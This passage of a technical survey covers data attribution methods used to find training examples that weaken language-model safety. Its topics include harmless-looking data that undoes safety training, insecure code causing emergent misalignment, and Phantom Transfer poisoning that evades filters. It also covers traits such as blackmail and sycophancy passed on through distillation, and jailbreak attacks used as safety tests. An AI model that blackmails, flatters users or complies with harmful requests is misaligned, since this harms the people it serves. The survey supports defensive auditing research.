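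If $N$ documents describe a function, recall is the share of them that a method places in its top $N$. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.02.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
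| Keyword search (BM25) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The number of times the model saw each document changes across the table along with repetition. Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were fifty. Compressing the gradients also explains part of TRAK's decline. With about 127,000 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51.

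They then added one-line distractors that copied the query's wording and gave the same answer but named a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to 0.01 or less, and EK-FAC's dropped to between 0.01 and 0.18. Representation similarity found nothing, while keyword search still scored at least 0.89.

In a second task, the model learned rules such as sending suitcases with a red strap to one queue and the rest to another. EK-FAC's recall never exceeded 0.32 on this task, and keyword search was again perfect.

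### Why the gradients miss the evidence

Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the standard training loss, $-\log p$ for a correct token with probability $p$. They compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients are

$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad \nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big) = -\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

so the first is $1-p$ times the second. They point in the same direction, but the standard loss keeps only half of the gradient's length at $p = 0.5$ and 1% at $p = 0.99$. A model that has learned a fact is confident about the tokens that state it, so these tokens contribute little to the document's score.

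Averaging over tokens then obscures most of the remaining signal, because a typical document in the first task has about 240 tokens and only a few of them give the function's value.

The first fix is to compute the gradients with the log-odds loss, and the second is to average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test of the dot product with distractors, recall was 0.01 with neither fix, 0.35 with only the first, 0.30 with only the second and 1.00 with both. Together, the fixes raised average recall across all the tasks by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

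Document length accounts for some of this gain. The distractors have only about 12 tokens, so averaging dilutes their scores much less than those of the real documents. With the log-odds loss, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised the dot product's recall with distractors from 0.05 to 0.85.

The fixes worked less well on the routing rules, where EK-FAC's average recall rose from 0.19 to 0.55. The best number of tokens also varied between tasks, and an auditor with no labelled examples has no direct way to choose it.

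The log-odds loss departs from the derivation of influence functions because the model was trained with the standard loss. It may work because it partly restores the larger gradients that these tokens had earlier in training.

### Stating a fact and causing the answer

Better recall helps an auditor little if removing the documents doesn't change the model, so Yu and colleagues also tested removal on an older benchmark of real facts. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts it had learned. The benchmark labels 11,522 examples as stating those facts. Each method then selected the same number of examples to remove before retraining.

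| Examples chosen by | Share of labelled examples removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The labels | 100% | 9 points |
| Keyword search | 76% | 15 points |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 points |
| TRAK with the log-odds loss | 24% | 40 points |
| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 points |
| EK-FAC with both fixes | 28% | 46 points |

Removing every labelled example barely affected the model. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected did five times as much damage, although they included only 28% of the labelled ones. Accuracy on other facts of the same type also fell by 14 points, so part of the damage came from losing examples that teach the general form of an answer. Nearly all of EK-FAC's gain came from the new loss, and only about two points came from selecting tokens.

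Jiao and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B on a smaller version of this benchmark. Keyword search placed 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS placed only 4%. But the model still answered 39% of the questions correctly when retrained without keyword search's top ten examples, and 29% when retrained without LESS's top ten.

In another test, they taught models consistent falsehoods, such as answering "Canada" where "Italy" was correct. Representation similarity and gradient cosine similarity both found 63% of the false examples for the 8-billion-parameter model. After they removed each method's ten top-ranked examples for each falsehood and retrained, the false answers persisted in 20% of cases with representation similarity and 1% with gradient cosine similarity.

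### Why the studies disagree

Representation similarity looks excellent in the first study by Li, Zhao and colleagues and almost useless in the one by Yu and colleagues, although both compare the final layer's activations at the last token. The results differ because of the task. Activations clearly separate instructions for identity theft from advice on recycling paper, but they do not seem to separate fifty sets of documents about similar functions when the only relevant difference is a name earlier in the text. RepT's tests are mostly of the first type, since even its false facts all gave the same wrong answer, such as sodium instead of silver.

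Keyword search benefits from a different feature of the data, the invented functions' unique names, which appear in both the query and the right documents. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) weakened such clues. They trained nine models on 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles, paraphrased some of the sources, and added decoys that kept an article's subject but not the facts needed for the answer. They also disguised many of the questions. The best of eleven text-search methods placed a correct source in its top ten only 37% of the time.

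### When a classifier or a text search is enough

A safety classifier is the better first tool when the harm is visible in the text. It reads each example once, needs neither a query nor a fine-tuned model, and can distinguish a harmful answer from a refusal. For faults outside its categories, such as wrong arithmetic, a general judge model with suitable instructions can flag the bad examples instead. Neither can show which of many bad examples matter most, as Paulo and colleagues found with their career-advice examples.

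Text search is better when the output contains something distinctive, such as an unusual name, a quotation or a suspected trigger. Yu and colleagues ran a keyword search over 5,000 documents in a few seconds, while computing EK-FAC scores along with two simpler gradient scores took them about 39 hours on one GPU.

Gradient-based methods are worth the extra computation when the text gives no such clue, as with the wrong maths solutions that Kowal and colleagues' vector filter sometimes missed, or when a developer wants to know which examples to remove to change the model. In the second case, even if the method scores highly at finding planted examples, the developer should retrain without the examples it selects and compare the result with a model retrained after removing an equal number at random.

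## Can attribution audit alignment data in which nothing looks harmful?

A careful reader could have found most of the planted examples by looking for harmful answers, insults or wrong facts. Attribution would be more useful if it could find examples that weaken a model's safety without containing anything objectionable. Such examples exist, and researchers can use gradient scores to pick out groups of them. But the groups they have tested range from 100 to about 376,000 examples, and the results are much weaker evidence about any single example.

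### Harmless examples that undo safety training

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched the instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly for such examples. They used keywords to remove malicious prompts and refusals, then chose 100 of the remaining examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on those alone for five passes and sent it 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. Attack success, the share of answers given the worst grade, was 0% before fine-tuning.

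They chose the examples by comparing them with ten harmful requests and compliant answers, all about illegal activities. Representation matching picks the examples whose final activations are most similar to those of the harmful ones. Gradient matching also uses a safe reference set, which pairs the same ten requests with safe answers such as refusals. With $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ as the average gradients of the two sets, the score of an example $z$ is

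$$g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

A high score means a training step on $z$ should make the harmful answers more likely relative to the safe ones. He et al. scaled the gradients to unit length and computed them from only the first ten tokens of each response, which usually show whether the model is complying or refusing.

| Training data | Attack success, Alpaca | Attack success, Dolly |
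| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset, one pass | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Training on the selected Alpaca examples did about as much damage as training on 100 openly harmful examples, which gave 65.8%. Many of the selected Alpaca examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems.

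Gradient matching failed without the safe reference set. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by similarity to the harmful answers alone, the top 100 examples produced an attack success rate of 46.6% and the bottom 100 produced 53.1%. With the safe set, the rates were 66.5% and 3.8%. A likely reason is that a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request share features such as subject and vocabulary. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels much of what they share and leaves the difference between complying and refusing. Coalson and colleagues subtracted a gradient for harmless text for a similar reason when they traced toxic language.

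The model was trained on only these 100 examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute when a model is trained on all of Alpaca.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, developed a faster gradient method and used it to filter a much larger dataset. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, stores compressed gradients in the same way as LoRIF, with one column $u$ and one row $v$ for each layer. It leaves out the curvature and uses only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. The backward pass can then stop early, which saves most of its computation. The score of a training example $x$ for a target response $t$ is

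$$s(x,t) = \sum_{\ell} \big(u_\ell^{x}\cdot u_\ell^{t}\big)\big(v_\ell^{x}\cdot v_\ell^{t}\big)$$

which equals the dot product of the two compressed gradients.

The inverse Hessian, which accounts for curvature, can change the order of the scores as well as their size. Leaving it out can therefore change the ranking, although Reddy and colleagues argue that they can drop it because they only need a ranking. Li, Le and colleagues got far less accurate scores on GPT-2 small without the inverse Hessian. SimpleLoRIF's scores may still be useful for choosing large groups, but there is little reason to expect them to be accurate for single examples.

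Reddy and colleagues first tested attribution on emergent misalignment. They took two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, collected the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and used these answers as the target. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so guessing gives 0.5.

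| Model | Before training on insecure code | After | After, using the other model's harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

For Mistral, the gradients clearly link the insecure code to harmful answers unrelated to code. The link is weak for Qwen, where the secure example scores higher in about four pairs out of ten. When Mistral's answers are used as the target for Qwen, the secure example scores higher in most pairs.

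Even the scores for Mistral may partly reflect which texts a model had already seen, because both models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. In a real audit, every example would come from the training set, so this difference would be absent.

### Filtering a million examples

For the second test, Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, an open instruction dataset. The target was 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a published collection with safety labels. Computing the gradients with a small separate model, Qwen3 0.6B, took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples, about 188,000, and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

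They fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu and on several alternatives, with three seeds each. One alternative left out the 20% of examples that a judge model, Qwen3 8B, had rated least safe. Another used He and colleagues' formula with reference sets from SafeRLHF. The main safety test was GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it. The table gives the attack's success rate.

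| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by judge model | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' formula | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of up to 22%, which is a relative figure for the three smaller models. For Qwen, attack success fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%, a relative reduction of 22%. For the larger Llama, it fell by only 4.7 points, but the relative reduction was 40% because the starting rate was low.

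SafeTulu did better than random removal by 15.0 points for Qwen, 9.7 and 6.7 for the other two small models, and 2.7 for the larger Llama, which shows how much the choice of examples mattered. ActorBreaker, an attack that builds up to a harmful request gradually over a conversation, also succeeded least often with SafeTulu, although its success rate for Qwen was still 36.3%. The models' refusals of harmless requests showed no consistent change, so they did not become safer simply by refusing more. Scores on maths, coding and general knowledge mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

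The comparison with the judge model is less fair than it looks. The judge graded each example from 0 to 5, and when examples at the cutoff had the same grade, the program chose between them at random. The judge's filter removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three maths collections, and 15.5% of two others. Reddy and colleagues take these similar rates as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content. A simpler explanation is that nearly all of these examples had the same grade and the program removed them at random. In that case, the judge graded only about 5% of Tulu 3 as less safe, and roughly three-quarters of its removals were random.

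Attack success on Llama 3.2 1B after removing different shares of the data supports this explanation:

| Share removed | Judge model | SimpleLoRIF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The two filters performed about equally well when they removed up to 10% of the data. At 20%, SimpleLoRIF did clearly better, when the judge had probably run out of examples it could tell apart. This is good evidence that gradients contain useful information about data that looks harmless. But removing 40% cancelled the gain, and the scores don't show how much to remove. A developer would have to find the right share by retraining with different amounts removed, then measure the benefit on a different safety test, because picking the best of several results makes the gain look larger than it is.

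### What the removed examples have in common

Reddy and colleagues compared the examples that SimpleLoRIF removed with those it kept. In one maths collection, the removed examples were 1.71 times as likely to contain a Python error message. In another collection, the filter was more likely to remove simple requests to write a Python function and arithmetic told as a story, and more likely to keep problems that needed calculus or were solved with explicit algebra.

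They suggest that direct answers may teach a general habit of immediate compliance, which would fit the lists and maths problems He and colleagues found in Alpaca. But they call the patterns "suggestive rather than established" and do not claim that these features reduce safety. For future work, they propose testing this by removing only the examples with error messages and retraining.

The filter also removed many examples that teach safety. It removed 39.4% of the examples from WildJailbreak and 41.0% of those from WildGuardMix, two collections of safety training data. Both rates are about twice the filter's average. One of the removed examples was a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Jiao and colleagues had found the same confusion between refusals and harmful answers in other attribution methods.

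The likely cause is that SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe responses, so a refusal can score highly because it is about the same subject. The two-sided formula should avoid this, but it lowered attack success less than SimpleLoRIF in all four models. The two filters also grouped the reference responses differently, so the experiment doesn't show whether the subtraction helped or hurt. Losing safety examples might also explain why removing 40% of the data made the model less safe again.

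The experiment provides very little information about individual examples, because retraining without the whole group measures only their combined effect. For Qwen, if the 15-point difference from random removal were spread evenly over the 188,000 examples, each would account for less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The group probably contains some examples that reduce safety, many that make no difference and some that protect it.

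### One example behind many answers

Li, Le and colleagues looked for a single example relevant to safety among the 2.2 million examples used to fine-tune OLMo-3-7B. They searched for examples that both LoRIF and LoGRA ranked first for many queries but that representation similarity did not retrieve. In one prominent result, the prompt requests a discriminatory monologue set in an imagined future and presents it as neutral documentation. The assistant considers the safety problem and adds a disclaimer, then writes the monologue.

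The queries that led to this example looked nothing like it. They included questions about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a case of legal negligence. Li, Le and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to add a disclaimer and then comply, and that it reused this pattern on other sensitive subjects. They propose replacing such responses with safer ones and testing the model again.

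They offer this only as a plausible interpretation, and they did not retrain the model without the example. They also selected the example because the methods disagreed about it, so it can't show how often gradient methods find something that a similarity search misses. Another possibility is that the example has a large gradient, which can rank it first for many unrelated queries. The queries all concerned sensitive matters, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

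A person reading this example would also see that it is harmful. Attribution helped by picking out this one response among millions, though a safety classifier might have flagged it too.

### Traits spread over a whole dataset

Ranking training examples is most useful when a few of them matter much more than the rest. This may not hold when a model is trained on another model's outputs. In an example from Anthropic, a teacher model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them comes to prefer owls too, although nothing in the numbers refers to owls. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model.

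*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents a related attack that also works between different models, including GPT-4.1. The paper reports that a defender who knows exactly how the attacker made the poisoned data still can't filter it out. Having another model paraphrase every example doesn't stop the attack either.

Suppose a trait is spread evenly over 5,000 examples. Even if every influence score were exact, deleting the 50 highest-ranked examples would remove only about 1% of the signal. The scores would all be small and similar, and an auditor could easily mistake them for noise.

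It may still be possible to discover what the dataset teaches. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) uses the poisoned and clean datasets from Phantom Transfer as a testbed and reports that GradDiff, an unsupervised method, can identify the poisoned trait. An auditor who knew the trait would have a behaviour to test for and a query to trace. However, the testbed is favourable because it includes a clean counterpart of the poisoned data, which an auditor would rarely have.

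Rosser and colleagues chose this testbed because the same problem arises without an attacker. When developers train a model on a teacher's responses, the student can inherit unwanted traits along with the teacher's abilities. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy showed this for negative emotion, blackmail by AI agents and political censorship. Filtering out responses that obviously displayed the trait did not always stop the student from acquiring it.

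*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* considers several possible reasons, one of which is that the model infers from all of its fine-tuning data what kind of assistant would have written it, then adopts that assistant's other traits. If so, a response could help pass on a trait without displaying it, by being typical of the teacher. Removing the most obvious examples of the trait would still leave plenty of evidence about what the teacher was like.

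### Good advice in the wrong context

A dataset can also cause harm even when every response in it is appropriate. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 questions and answers from one of three subjects. They then asked the models 1,000 questions about a related subject where the same kind of answer would be wrong. For example, keeping research data is good practice, but an app that keeps its users' personal data may violate their privacy. A judge model graded the answers, and the table gives the range of misaligned answers across the four models.

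| Training data | Test questions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

General safety tests barely detected the change. On the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used to measure emergent misalignment, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. Mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding correct answers from the affected subject did.

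Bakman and colleagues deliberately worded the test questions like the training data. Rewording them reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. They explain the remaining effect by showing that the two kinds of question already had similar activations in the original model, so fine-tuning shifted both similarly. They also report the effect in Dolly, which nobody had designed to produce it.

Influence scores might well trace a bad privacy answer to the advice about research data, although Bakman and colleagues' main experiments do not test this. But a reviewer who read those examples would find nothing wrong and might dismiss the result as an error. Deleting them would also remove good advice, so it is better to add examples about privacy.

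Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also make bad data more effective, so judging each example separately can miss harm that comes from their combination.

### What an audit needs

An audit should start with a behaviour stated precisely enough to measure before and after fine-tuning. "Recommends keeping users' personal data without their consent" is specific enough to test, but "unsafe" is too broad, because a model can pass general safety tests and still give bad advice about privacy. If the original model already behaves this way, the fine-tuning data may not be responsible.

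The auditor then needs a reference set of responses that show the behaviour, preferably paired with good responses to the same prompts. An experiment by He and colleagues suggests a way to check this set. The auditor fine-tunes one copy of the model on the 100 highest-ranked examples and another on the 100 lowest-ranked. If both copies become unsafe, the ranking doesn't measure what it should. The check takes little compute, since each copy trains for only 25 optimiser steps with their settings. The choice of model also matters. A small, separate model was good enough to choose the data for SafeTulu, but the link between insecure code and harmful answers appeared clearly only in a model that had already become misaligned.

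A list of flagged examples is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many harmful ones it misses. The AUC alone doesn't provide this. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 examples are harmful and the auditor sets the threshold so that it flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, the two AUCs from the insecure-code test imply the following:

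| AUC | Harmful examples found | Harmful examples missed | Harmless examples flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.865 | About 470 | About 530 | 4,950 |
| 0.604 | About 100 | About 900 | 4,950 |

Even the better ranking misses more than half of the harmful examples, and over 90% of the examples it flags are harmless.

An auditor can measure the miss rate by planting examples known to cause the behaviour. If the method finds all of 60 planted examples, its miss rate is probably below 5%. The planted examples must look as harmless as the ones the auditor is worried about, since openly harmful ones would make the test too easy. The result applies only to the kind of example planted. A method that finds every insecure program could still miss examples that pass on a trait through a teacher model's style.

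Finally, the auditor should test the flagged group by retraining without it, using several seeds. The auditor should compare the results with those from removing random examples and from removing examples chosen by a judge model, using whatever number of removals works best for the judge. If the flagged examples are useful, the auditor can rewrite their responses instead of deleting them. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting changed a model's behaviour much more than deletion did.

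If removing the group helps, the auditor can divide it and repeat the experiment, but this narrows down the cause only so far. For Qwen, removing SimpleLoRIF's 188,000 examples did 15 points better than random removal, with a standard error of about 2.6 points for three seeds each. If the effect is spread evenly, half of the group would account for 7.5 points, which is still detectable. A quarter, or 47,000 examples, would account for less than 4 points, which three seeds could not reliably distinguish from chance. The search would get further if a small part of the group caused most of the effect.

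## What changes when the training signal is a preference or a reward?

The instruction data behind SafeTulu contains answers for a model to copy. Much safety training instead uses comparisons between two answers or scores for single answers. This changes what an example contributes and, in reinforcement learning, which examples exist.

A preference dataset consists of comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that gives each answer a score, and training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a simpler method that trains the assistant on the comparisons without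 a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### What one comparison contributes under DPO

Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the log probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and rejected answers. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and computes a scaled margin:

$$m = \beta\big[(s^+ - s^-) - (s^+_{\text{ref}} - s^-_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The margin measures how far training has moved the model towards preferring the chosen answer, and the constant $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, and the frozen reference has no gradient. The chain rule then gives the formula that *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) writes out:

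$$\nabla \ell = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\beta\,\big(\nabla s^+ - \nabla s^-\big)$$

A step against this gradient raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. (If the two answers have very similar gradients, the chosen answer's own probability can still fall.) The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is the comparison's weight:

| Scaled margin | −4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.018 |

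At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so every comparison has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. Once the model has learned a comparison and the margin has grown to 4, the weight is about 1/28 of that. The comparison therefore looks uninfluential at the end of training, even if it changed the model a lot earlier, just as a document does once the model assigns its tokens high probability.

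How misleading this is depends on the method. Suppose the margin is the model's only parameter and training on a single comparison has raised it from 0 to 4. Without that comparison, the margin would have stayed at 0.

| Method | Estimated drop in the margin |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient dot product, finished model | 0.018 |
| Influence function, damping of 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Influence function, no damping | 1.02 |
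| TracIn, summed over every step | 4 |

The undamped influence function does better than the dot product because it divides by the curvature, $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, which has shrunk along with the gradient. Damping removes most of that correction. TracIn is accurate here because its sum is the distance the margin moved. For DPO, this is a good reason to use gradients from several checkpoints, as LESS does.

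The formula gives both answers the same weight, but they may not matter equally in practice. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that performance depended mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on the quality of the rejected ones.

### Tracing a side effect of DPO

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri traced a harmful behaviour that nobody had deliberately introduced. After DPO on about 378,000 comparisons, the open model OLMo 2 7B complied with certain harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

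Their method uses activations instead of gradients but keeps the subtraction. For each comparison, they subtracted the average activations on the rejected answer from those on the chosen one. For the query, they took 150 prompts that showed the behaviour and subtracted the activations on the old answers from those on the new ones. The score is the cosine similarity between the two differences. All the activations come from the model before DPO, so a comparison doesn't lose its score once the model has learned it.

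They removed the 30,000 highest-scoring comparisons, 8% of the dataset, and repeated DPO from the same starting model. Harmful answers to 120 test prompts fell by 63%. This was a larger reduction than with LESS adapted to DPO, or with a judge model that rated how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. But both alternatives did better for the smallest removal they tried. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 once they had built the query, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

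Many of the top comparisons looked mislabelled, because the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. In one, the request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the top 30,000, harmful answers fell by 78% and the score on a maths test fell slightly. The DPO gradient may explain why swapping did more than removal. At a margin of zero, a swapped comparison has exactly the opposite gradient, so swapping changes the update by twice as much as removing the comparison would.

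Twenty language models wrote the answers in the dataset. Dropping every comparison that involved any of four of these models reduced the behaviour by 84%, although each ranking method picked a different four. All these interventions changed thousands of comparisons at once, so they provide little evidence of whether any single comparison had the effect its score implies.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, also found that DPO on two other open preference datasets, Dolci and the Tulu 3 dataset, improved general performance but made models substantially more likely to answer harmful requests. The comparisons responsible often used a fictional setting to justify an unsafe answer. Ai2, the institute that publishes Dolci and the Olmo models, points out that this kind of tracing requires the preference data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished model.

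In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted the effects of DPO on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from the dataset alone. For each of many values, they measured how far the activation differences in the dataset's comparisons pointed along a direction representing that value. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the changes after training. This is good evidence that activation differences can predict what a whole preference dataset teaches, but it doesn't show what happens when part of the dataset is missing.

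### Finding biased labels in reward model data

A reward model's loss has the same form as DPO's, with the difference between the two answers' scores in place of the margin. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions can find biased labels in preference data. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public collection of human judgements and made two versions, one with 6.56% of the labels swapped to favour the longer answer and one with 4.17% swapped to favour the more sycophantic answer. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each version and scored the comparisons with DataInf, using compressed gradients.

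The query was the loss on a separate set of comparisons without the bias. For length, this set had 2,629 comparisons in which the chosen answer was helpful and short. For sycophancy, it had 171 in which the chosen answer was helpful and objective. A positive score meant the comparison raised this loss, so the swapped comparisons should score highest. The table gives the probability that a swapped comparison scored higher than an unswapped one (the AUC).

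| Method | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Nearest neighbours in activation space | 0.582 | 0.533 |

At the same false positive rate, influence scores also found more of the swapped labels than GPT-4o did when it judged which answer was more helpful.

Most of the flagged comparisons would still be false alarms. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the labels swapped for length also flags 34% of the others. It would flag about 790 swapped comparisons and 4,700 unswapped ones, so one flag in seven would be correct. For sycophancy, about one in sixteen would be correct.

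Some of those false alarms were probably real errors, because many of the original labels were wrong. When Min and colleagues scored the original data for length bias, human annotators judged 47 of the top 100 comparisons to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference data is noisy and reports that filtering out noisy examples with influence functions produced stronger reward models.

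A query set of fifty comparisons was enough for accurate detection, but using a query set from a different dataset lowered the AUC to 0.620.

Min and colleagues also swapped the labels with the highest scores and retrained the reward model. The table shows its accuracy on comparisons where the chosen answer was short and on those where it was long.

| Training labels | Short answer chosen | Long answer chosen |
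| --- | --- | --- |
| With length bias added | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Top 6.56% swapped | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| Top 9.84% swapped | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original | 58.5% | 41.8% |

When the researchers swapped as many labels as they had corrupted, both figures came close to those for the original data. Swapping more raised the first figure further but lowered the second, so the reward model may simply have learned to prefer short answers. The same short-answer set served as both the query and the test, which favours the method.

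### From the reward model to the assistant

Min and colleagues did not train an assistant with their reward models, so their results don't show how a biased label affects what users see. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tried to cover the whole training sequence by applying DataInf to each stage with that stage's own loss. For reinforcement learning, they used the reward model's loss, so those scores describe how a comparison shaped the reward model, but not how the assistant responded to the rewards. They considered attribution by retraining infeasible in this setting.

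In their behavioural tests, they fine-tuned four models on the chosen answers, then continued with either reinforcement learning or DPO. The models' rate of agreement with stereotypes rose from less than 40% to over 80%, and most of the increase came from the initial fine-tuning. An auditor who scored only the later preference training would therefore have missed most of the cause.

### Why reinforcement learning breaks the standard derivation

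Influence functions are derived for a fixed dataset, in which removing one example leaves the others unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data. It writes answers, training updates it on them, and the updated model writes the next round.

Suppose the garden centre trains its assistant this way and leaves one prompt out of the first round. The parameters are then slightly different, so in the second round the assistant may word its answer about weedkiller differently, earn a different reward and learn something else. After many rounds, the runs with and without the prompt may have few answers in common. The leave-one-out effect of the prompt includes all these later differences.

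Replaying the recorded answers without that prompt would not measure this, because the altered model might never have produced those answers. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) shows that such replays do not in general determine the effect of one piece of training data, and identifies conditions under which recorded data are enough. Differentiating through the run is also difficult because sampling an answer is a random, discrete step.

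### Attribution within a single round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by scoring each round separately. Once the model has written a round's answers, they form a fixed dataset, and a TracIn-style dot product can estimate what each contributed to that round's update. The measurement is

$$\phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

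where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$, and the advantage $\hat A$ estimates how much better the answer did than expected. Answers with positive scores help the model earn more reward.

In simple games and control tasks, Hu and colleagues removed the records with negative scores from one round of training and reran it from the same starting point, which consistently improved performance. In a small grid game, the most harmful records often had wrong advantage estimates, such as a bad move that got credit for a good result.

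Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. In every round, they dropped the answers with negative scores, about half of the total, which cut the total running time to roughly a quarter. This shows that the scores can select useful training data. But they acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation, so an auditor can't read a score as the effect of an answer on the finished model.

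### Following an effect into later rounds

An answer that looks harmful in its own round can still help later. *RL-IF* gives two such cases from a game about landing a spacecraft, and extends unrolling across rounds to account for them. Let $d$ be the shift in the parameters when a round begins and $\Delta$ the shift so far. A training step on a batch of $b$ samples then turns $\Delta$ into

$$\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{b}H\Big)\Delta \;-\; \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla\ell(x)\,\big(\nabla\log P(x)\cdot d\big)$$

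where $H$ is the batch's summed Hessian and $P(x)$ the probability that the model generates sample $x$. The first term is the same as in ordinary unrolling. The second accounts for the new data: the shift $d$ makes some samples more likely and others less, which changes how much their gradients count.

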